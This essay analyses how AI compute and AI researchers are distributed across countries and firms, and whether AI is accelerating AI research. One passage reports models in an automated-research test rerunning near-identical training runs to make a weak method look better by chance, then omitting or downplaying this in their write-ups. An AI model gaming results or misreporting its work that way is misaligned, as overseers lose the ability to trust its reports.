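Since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. The estimates rely mainly on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so analysts can follow shipments from there.

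Customs records alone cannot show which shipments contain AI chips. According to the World Trade Atlas, a website that charts trade data, the international product codes for chips and computers do not separate AI processors from ordinary chips and PCs. Two countries may also record the same trade differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A researcher who used only Malaysia's records would wrongly count most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

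The two figures for China, just over 5 per cent by ownership and about 10 per cent by location, measure different things. The ownership figure covers chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to Chinese companies up to the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The location figure covers chips that ended up in China, whoever owns them, and runs into 2026.

Smuggling may account for much of the gap. China's 5 per cent share of 20 million H100e is about a million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 would raise that share to between 8 and 9 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records will also miss smuggled chips that nobody declares, so the location figure doesn't fully count smuggled compute either.

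Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a Chinese developer rents servers in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. American export rules generally permit such rentals, with restrictions on certain customers and uses, so rented chips may be a substantial part of what Chinese developers can use. There is no estimate of China's share by use.

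The unit also affects China's share. By number of chips, China has about 18 per cent of the world total, as 何 reports, compared with 10 per cent by computing power. These shares imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. One reason is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as about 224,000 H100e. But Nvidia gave the H20 a very fast connection to its memory, so it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the computing power that Chinese companies own would more than double. China's 5 per cent is therefore probably too low for inference, even without counting smuggled or rented chips.

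China looks much larger relative to the United States when measured by electrical capacity than by AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 data centres in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. China therefore has more than 40 per cent of the American capacity, but only about a seventh of the American AI compute by Epoch AI's customs estimates. Most of the difference probably comes from buildings full of ordinary servers and from less powerful AI chips. The paper also reports that earlier published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15.

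There is much less evidence on other countries. The World Bank reports that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where several customers rent space in one building. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. These figures measure electrical capacity for all kinds of computing and leave out the data centres that technology companies build for themselves. AI compute is probably even more unevenly distributed, because most of the largest AI sites are company-built data centres in the United States.

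*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, provides a baseline from early 2025. They gathered public reports on about 500 systems and found about three-quarters of the combined performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. They estimated that their database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so a few large unreported sites in China could have changed the result noticeably. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

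China's lower share in the customs data, 10 per cent instead of 15, may therefore reflect better coverage rather than a real decline. However, Epoch AI did find that China's share of ownership had fallen over time. All the methods place roughly three-quarters of the measured compute in the United States, so this estimate is fairly secure despite the gaps in each method.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

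National totals do not show where the largest concentrations of chips are. Companies announce some sites, and several websites list others, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that these lists vary in accuracy and completeness. Satellite images can be used to check them independently. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where it is hard to hide.

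Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres begins with news reports, permits and satellite images. An analyst looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The size and type of the cooling units, and the number of fans on them, then indicate how much heat they can remove. The researchers worked out this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The rest is arithmetic:

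IT power = heat capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ total IT power needed per chip.

IT power is the electricity that the computers themselves can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The power needed per chip includes a share of the memory, networking and other equipment around it. For Nvidia's GB200 system, this total is 1.74 times the power of the chip alone. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site contains, the analyst infers the type from what its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The type then determines how many H100e the chips amount to.

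An image of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute. The model is usually less accurate. Where other reference figures were available, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of them. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

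Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger data centre in Memphis, allows a check on the whole calculation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 chillers in images from September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later described the site's first cluster in a filing for investors: about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts, apparently for the servers alone. Other IT equipment adds 14 per cent, so

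210 megawatts × 1.14 = 239 megawatts of IT power,

and 110,000 processors at about 2.53 H100e each come to 278,000 H100e. By June 2026 the filing and new construction pointed to 440,000 processors, 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100e. The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts, roughly 10 per cent less. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for the site to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e, the most of any data centre it knows of.

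Huawei has published no comparable filing for its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, so the estimate depends much more on images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found nearly identical buildings in three zones. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers to support many AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of the four appeared to be in use, based on water vapour above a tower and coloured ghost images around fans, a sign that the blades were turning.

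Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows for unfilled space in the four buildings by applying the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent, which reduces their 286 megawatts to about 216. The three operating buildings account for 170 of those megawatts. They probably contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, based on Huawei's sales four months before each building opened. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the newer chips supply about 80,000 H100e, and the older ones bring the total to 81,000.

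That was about 7 per cent of the estimate for Colossus 2 at the time, and about 5.5 per cent of the later estimate. The 90 per cent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and even the upper end is well below a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2's larger power capacity explains only part of the difference. On the earlier figures, it had 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger but 14 times as much computing power, because Nvidia's chips perform more operations per watt.

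Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but the comparison does not measure the two countries' total compute. China could have many smaller sites, and researchers most easily miss data centres under 100 megawatts. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46 per cent of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is much higher than the 10 to 20 per cent in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but the location of about half of the world's AI compute is still unknown.

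The method can also fail at sites that researchers have found. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Researchers can catch such mistakes by checking permits, but many local governments do not publish them.

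Cooling equipment indicates how much a site can run, but the site may run less. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because chips sometimes stand idle or need maintenance. Images of the cooling equipment also do not show who is using the chips. Colossus 2, for example, has at least three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor.

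## Counting AI researchers and tracking where they work

Researchers are harder to count than chips, which can be estimated from sales records and cooling towers. Analysts estimate the number of researchers from conference papers, patents, shared code and online career profiles. The total depends heavily on who qualifies. Zeki, a British company that sells data on scientists and engineers, covered 140,000 top AI specialists in its 2024 report, according to HRTech Cube (2024). A year later, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) put the number at 800,000. The number of top researchers cannot have grown almost sixfold in a year, so most of the increase must come from a wider definition or better coverage. *Technical Tiers* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, starts from 1.6 million people in 31 countries and then separates deep-learning specialists from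 software developers and people in non-technical jobs.

Country rankings also depend on who counts as AI talent. ThePrint (2026) reports that India ranks first on LinkedIn's index of AI skills, which people list on their own profiles, but a distant second to the United States in Zeki's count of authors and inventors.

### Samples of conference authors

One way around the problem is to pick a group that most experts would accept as strong researchers and find out where they work. MacroPolo (2020), the think tank of the Paulson Institute, did this in its first Global AI Talent Tracker. It took 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions. MacroPolo chose them at random, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a summary of the study. It looked up where each of them had taken a first degree, gone to graduate school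 and found work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for the 2022 conference.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. For a random sample of 675 people, the margin of error on the American share in 2019 is

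1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 675) ≈ 0.037,

or just under 4 percentage points either way, and the American share fell by 17.

American research output at NeurIPS probably grew even though its share fell, because the conference nearly doubled in size. If the average paper had as many authors in both years, American institutions accounted for the equivalent of about 840 papers in 2019 (59 per cent of 1,428) and 1,120 in 2022, a rise of a third. The same calculation for China gives a much faster increase, from about 160 to 750.

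The tracker treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, because degrees are easier to look up than citizenship. Somebody who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California therefore counts as American. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) concluded that the United States still produced a larger share of top AI researchers than China, while nearly half of MacroPolo's 2022 sample had first degrees from China. Which country produced more may depend on which degree one counts, since a researcher can have a bachelor's degree from Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford.

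In 2019, 56 per cent of the authors with Chinese first degrees were studying or working at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. The worry in Washington was that political tension would send those in America home. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up the 100 people of Chinese origin in the original sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

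With a sample of 100, the true share of stayers could plausibly be between 79 and 92 per cent, but even 79 per cent would rule out a mass return. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

About 398 of the 675 authors, or 59 per cent, worked at American institutions in 2019. Without the 13 who left, the figure is 385, or 57 per cent, so departures from this group would explain only about 2 points of the 17-point fall in the American share. Most of the change must have come from newer authors, including many who had never worked in the United States. MacroPolo found that more Chinese researchers were staying in China and that one in five Indian researchers now worked in India, whereas nearly all had gone abroad in 2019. Across the whole sample, 42 per cent worked outside their country of origin in 2022, down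 13 points from 2019.

Sheehan and Zhuang also count all 100 people equally, although some are far more influential than others. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Of the other returnees, one also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

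The method's main weakness is its reliance on one conference. MacroPolo (2019), in a forerunner of the tracker, conceded that a fuller picture would need citation counts, other conferences and machine-learning contests. A sample of authors also leaves out the engineers who make large training runs work, unless they publish. The last round dates from December 2022, so it describes the field just after ChatGPT appeared.

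### Databases of authors and inventors

A database can cover far more people than a conference sample and can be updated every year. The best-known figures of this kind appear in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. It uses Zeki's data on people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of these people, India 50,460, Germany 48,520 and the United Kingdom 34,370. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore led with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

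Zeki's figures exclude China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains in its appendix that Zeki identified 658,000 people elsewhere and that the tables cover 21 countries. Those countries have about 523,000 people in total, 42 per cent of them in the United States. The American share of the 2022 NeurIPS sample is also 42 per cent, but that sample includes China. Without authors at Chinese institutions, the share would be 42 ÷ 72, or 58 per cent. The United States therefore seems to have a larger lead among authors at a selective conference than in Zeki's much broader group.

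In the finding that drew most attention, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017. This is probably a drop in net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, although the wording suggests a count of arrivals. The chapter defines mobility as net flow, and Stanford HAI's web page sets the claim beside a chart of net flow, but the chapter does not define the 89 per cent itself.

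Net flow can fall sharply while many researchers are still arriving. Suppose 400 researchers arrive in a month and 75 leave, for a net gain of 325. If arrivals then drop to 300 and departures rise to 274, the net gain falls by 92 per cent, to 26, although arrivals have fallen by only a quarter.

These invented numbers are close to the real net figures, which were 324.6 at the peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. Each is a 12-month rolling average, and the decimals in the data are all twelfths, so the figures appear to be people per month. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in the peak year and 312 in 2025. The real drop probably happened differently from the invented one. The AI Index also finds that arrivals and departures are both declining, as researchers increasingly stay where they are. If departures from the United States fell too, arrivals must have fallen by more people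 than the net figure did.

Stanford HAI adds that the decline is accelerating, "down 80% in the last year alone". The Next Web (2026) took this to mean that 80 per cent of the whole decline since 2017 happened in the last year. If the 2017 level is 100, the latest level is 11. If the flow fell by 80 per cent in the last year, it stood at 55 the year before, and about half of the total decline was recent. If 80 per cent of the total decline was recent, the flow stood at 82 the year before and then fell by 87 per cent. Stanford HAI's wording favours the first reading, an 80 per cent fall in one year. That reading also fits the net figures, which would then have risen from roughly 236 a month in 2017 to 325 at the 2022 peak, before falling to 130 in 2024 and 26 in 2025.

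Some of the latest drop may not be real, because people often update their profiles months after they move. Until they do, Zeki assumes that they still live in the last country on record. Zeki therefore undercounts recent moves in both directions, which pulls the net gain of a country that attracts researchers towards zero. Averaging over 12 months smooths the line but does not correct for the missing moves. If late updates explain much of the drop, the 2025 figure should rise when Zeki revises its data.

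Other evidence points to a milder slowdown. BCG (2026), a consultancy that tracks 221 million skilled workers, found that moves across borders by AI specialists fell by 12 per cent in 2025. That figure counts moves between all countries, so it could fall by 12 per cent while the American net gain fell by 80 per cent. BCG also found that the United States was extending its lead in skilled workers generally but not in AI.

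Even a real collapse in net arrivals would take years to show up in the American total. A gain of 312 people is 0.14 per cent of 220,520, and the peak gain was less than 2 per cent. Yearly changes in the total depend much more on how many people already in the country publish their first paper, and on whom Zeki decides to include.

### Job histories

Conference papers and national totals reveal little about which companies hire researchers from which others. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace these moves from 2010 to 2022. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and labelled any match an AI job. When someone left an AI job for any job at another company, they counted the move as an AI hire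 by the second company. They then compared these moves with all other job moves between the same kinds of company.

To measure how unequally the hires were spread, Li and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is based on the difference between every pair of firms:

G = Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| ÷ (2n<sup>2</sup>x̄),

where x<sub>i</sub> is the number of people firm i hired, n is the number of firms and x̄ is the average number of hires. The coefficient is 0 if every firm hires the same number and approaches 1 if one firm among many does all the hiring. Suppose four firms hire 1, 1, 2 and 6 people. The differences between the six pairs add up to 16, and the formula counts each pair twice, so

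G = 32 ÷ (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.4.

The Gini coefficient for AI hires rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022, and the share of those hires made by the top tenth of hiring firms rose from 55.8 to 73.0 per cent. Other hiring was more unequal throughout, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.885 and about 83 per cent of hires made by the top tenth. AI hiring was becoming more like the rest of the labour market, where large companies do most of the hiring.

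The Gini coefficient measures inequality among firms, whereas the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index used for chips measures market concentration. Two firms that split a market equally have a Gini coefficient of 0, although the market is highly concentrated. Conversely, if the top 100 of 1,000 firms took 73 per cent of hires in equal shares and the other 900 split the rest equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be about 54, far below the antitrust threshold of 1,800. The true index would be higher because the leading firms are not equal in size. Still, five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, whereas a tenth of the 2,255 firms in the American hiring network is about 225 firms.

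Part of the rise in inequality may also come from sparse early data. Li and colleagues leave out firms that hired nobody, so when there are few moves, many of the remaining firms have just one hire and look equal. In Southeast Asia in 2010, the eight firms that made AI hires all hired the same number, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. As more moves entered the data, the number of hires could vary more between firms. The coefficient also depends on which firms are included. Adding four firms with no hires to the example above would raise its coefficient from 0.4 to 0.7.

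Li and colleagues tested whether past hiring attracts more hiring. They model a firm's chance of making the next hire as proportional to k<sup>α</sup>, where k is the number of people it has already hired. If α is 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires is ten times as likely to make the next one. In the United States, α was 1.046 for AI hires and 0.965 for other hires, so such a firm was about 11 times as likely to make the next hire in AI and about 9 times as likely outside it. The advantage of an early lead was therefore slightly larger in AI. The lead itself may not be the cause, since a company with high pay or interesting work would attract people both early and late.

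Yet leading firms were less likely to keep their positions in AI than in other kinds of work. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which gives a firm a higher score the more people it hires and gives more weight to hires from other highly ranked firms. They called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the AI core kept its place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent of the core for other work. The figures were 66.9 and 91.0 per cent in Europe, and 32.0 and 79.8 per cent in Southeast Asia.

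Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the American ranking in 2022, so the turnover does not mean that the largest firms were losing their places. The core had some 225 firms, and much of the turnover could have happened near the bottom of it. Some of the turnover may also be noise, because firms make far fewer AI hires than other hires, and one or two people can move a small firm in or out of the top tenth.

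Keyword matching can also misclassify people. The list includes "semiconductor", "fraud detection" and "logistic regression", so a chip engineer or a bank's fraud analyst can count as an AI worker. A deep-learning researcher whose profile gives the title "member of technical staff" and no description does not count. The label also depends on the job a person leaves, so a physicist who moves into AI does not count as an AI hire, and a new graduate does not appear in the network.

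### Inside the frontier developers

All three methods are weakest at the companies that build the most capable models. Conference samples and author databases depend on people publishing, and Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold many basic details of their largest models. A researcher who published at a university before joining one of these companies may remain in Zeki's database because of those papers, but one who went straight into secret work may never enter it.

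Job histories should fill this gap, because employees of secretive companies still have career profiles. But Li and colleagues cover only publicly listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. They also assign subsidiaries to their parent company, so Google DeepMind's staff can't be separated from the rest of Alphabet's. And they stop at 2022, because later records capture job changes less completely. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses a similar set of 460 million records that runs to 2023, but it still ends before most of the industry's recent growth.

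Wang and colleagues also found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had few layers of management and routinely ran rapid experiments, but gained little when they hired from elsewhere. This is a reason to collect more than headcounts, since two laboratories with the same number of researchers could differ a good deal in what those researchers know how to do.

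Most public evidence on staffing at frontier developers in 2025 comes from scattered press reports. Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages of $200 million to $500 million that year, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Neither figure shows how many people work on Meta's most advanced models, or how many of those who left joined a competitor.

Suppose 100 researchers in California left Meta for OpenAI. The move could matter a great deal to both companies, but the American total in Zeki's data would stay at 220,520 and net migration would not change. A conference sample would pick up only those who kept publishing. A network of listed companies would show that Meta had 100 fewer employees, but not where they had gone.

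## Whether researchers limit AI progress, and what power they hold

A hundred new researchers could greatly speed up work at a company with idle chips, but if every chip is already busy, they may spend much of their time waiting to use one. Researchers' power over employers and governments therefore depends partly on whether AI progress is limited by a shortage of researchers or of compute.

### Whether people can make up for scarce chips

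Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes: a company short of chips can hire more people, who plan experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one sets the pace. A common formula gives research output F as

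F = (½C<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where C is compute and L is the number of researchers. Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1, and then hires more researchers without buying any chips. Its output becomes:

| Researchers | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 0 (perfect complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
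| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 1.98 | 1 |

When σ is 2, ten times as many researchers produce (½ + ½√10)<sup>2</sup> = 4.3 times the output. When σ is 0.5, output never quite doubles, however many researchers are added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. A company that could easily substitute compute for researchers should have bought much more compute per researcher, and these companies did. Their estimate of 2.58 means that when the price of compute halves relative to salaries, compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2<sup>2.58</sup>, or about six. This suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

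Whitfill and Wu then repeated the exercise, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, because tests on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Suppose compute per researcher rises sixfold, as above, but the largest training run also grows sixfold. A near-frontier experiment now needs six times as much compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much, and each researcher can run the same number as before. The company has kept the same ratio of experiments to researchers even though experiments became more expensive, as it would if the two were complements. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

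The main disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. The first estimate is the better guide if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed, small size, while the second is better if each new generation of models needs larger tests.

The 27 yearly observations are too few to decide between the two estimates, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate depends on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio varied. The first estimate is also uncertain. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness check, but one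 way of recalculating the price of compute lowers σ to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1.

For a 2023 report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as an important factor in their projects. *Resource Democratization*, a conference paper on the same survey, drew on more than 500 responses and found more concern about talent and data than about access to compute. But the researchers who most wanted extra compute already used more of it than their peers, according to a CSET passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Compute may therefore have limited the heaviest users first.

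CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* dates the survey answers to June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Since then, OpenAI's electrical capacity for computing has grown about 9.5-fold in the two years to the end of 2025 alone. Most AI researchers also never run an experiment near the frontier, so the survey is better evidence about the field as a whole than about the few leading companies.

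### Whether AI can replace researchers

If AI systems could do research on their own, developers could add researchers by running more copies. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more copies, which would find further improvements, and progress might accelerate without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu consider this plausible if labour and compute are substitutes. If they are complements, the copies would have to wait for experiments, as people do. The process would then stall unless each discovery made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu doubt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. It concludes that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to start such a process, though newer systems were probably getting close.

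In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether a model could carry out a whole research project. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and its share fell to 15 per cent once Owen and Bye corrected for this and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

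Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. A human would therefore have to check all of the work, which removes much of the saving. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of its result.

This was a single task with a demanding standard, since most human ideas also fail to become published successes. Developers have since released stronger models, and Owen and Bye themselves describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Still, another test found a similar gap between carrying out research and producing a worthwhile result. In the study behind AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers.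 They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Google DeepMind gave a similar account of its own work in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the long-run trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Argon's model card listed Google's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

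On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The phrase here means that AI systems help people design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

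The two statements could both be true if AI's help kept progress on its usual course as problems got harder, or if the help became more effective during the autumn. But the October statement came with measurements, while the main number in reports of the interview is the release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. These were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release variants more often without its best model improving any faster.

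The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On one reading, AI added 0.72 times the earlier pace (0.8 × 0.9), and without it Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

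That estimate covers well-specified tasks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from the most detailed study of the question whether people or chips were limiting the company's progress.

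Partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which half of the work is not coding. If nothing can replace that half, even instantaneous coding can at most double output. People who choose good questions and catch false results would then be the bottleneck, and employers would compete harder for them. This advantage would last only until AI could do those jobs too. Some analysts fear what a company or government could do once it no longer needed its staff to cooperate.

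### How states and companies compete for researchers

Governments still treat researchers as worth attracting, keeping or guarding. They can decide who enters a country, who leaves it and what knowledge people may share. In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 with many new petitions for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee is trivial beside the packages of $200 million or more that Meta reportedly offered some researchers the same year, but it may exceed a postdoctoral researcher's annual salary at a university. A flat fee like this probably pushes foreign talent towards the richest companies, even if it reduces the total number who come. Guidance issued a month later exempted people who switch to the visa from within the country, including many foreign students who stay after graduating.

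The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal confidential information. Such advice may help China keep people who already work there, but it has little effect on those who have settled abroad. Most of the Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked at American institutions stayed there.

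Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, so a chip company may need a licence before a foreign employee can see certain designs. Published research is exempt. Trade-secret law covers citizens and foreigners alike. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had copied files, which left evidence for prosecutors, but it is much harder to stop a researcher who leaves with only their experience.

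Companies compete for researchers mostly with money, and their large compute budgets help to explain how much they offer. A $200 million package paid out over four years costs $50 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. A researcher who made that much compute even 1 per cent more productive would be worth the cost. Investors also seem to value a company's ability to attract people. Li and colleagues found that when a listed company's position in the network of AI job moves improved by one standard deviation, its enterprise value was about 2.3 per cent higher the following year, after controlling for workforce size. The link may not be causal, because good prospects attract both investors and staff.

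Researchers can also become more concentrated when one company hires a team from another without buying it. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Google did not take a stake in Windsurf, which OpenAI had earlier planned to buy for about $3 billion. Cognition, a smaller firm, bought what remained of the company a few days later.

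To retain staff, some employers use non-compete terms, which bar people who leave from working for a rival for a set period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed non-competes of up to a year, on full pay, on some staff in Britain. A year is a long absence from a field in which the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Nearly all non-compete agreements are unenforceable in California, so companies there have to rely more on pay and on shares that staff forfeit if they leave early. This gives researchers with scarce skills more bargaining power in San Francisco than in London.

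### Staff as a check on their employers

Employees showed that bargaining power most clearly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

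The episode shows that staff can overrule a board when they act together and have somewhere else to go. It is much weaker evidence that they will use this power for safety. The board was the main formal check on the company's management, and it belonged to a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Employees also had a financial reason to want the company to survive, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board had behaved recklessly, and the letter is not enough to tell these motives apart.

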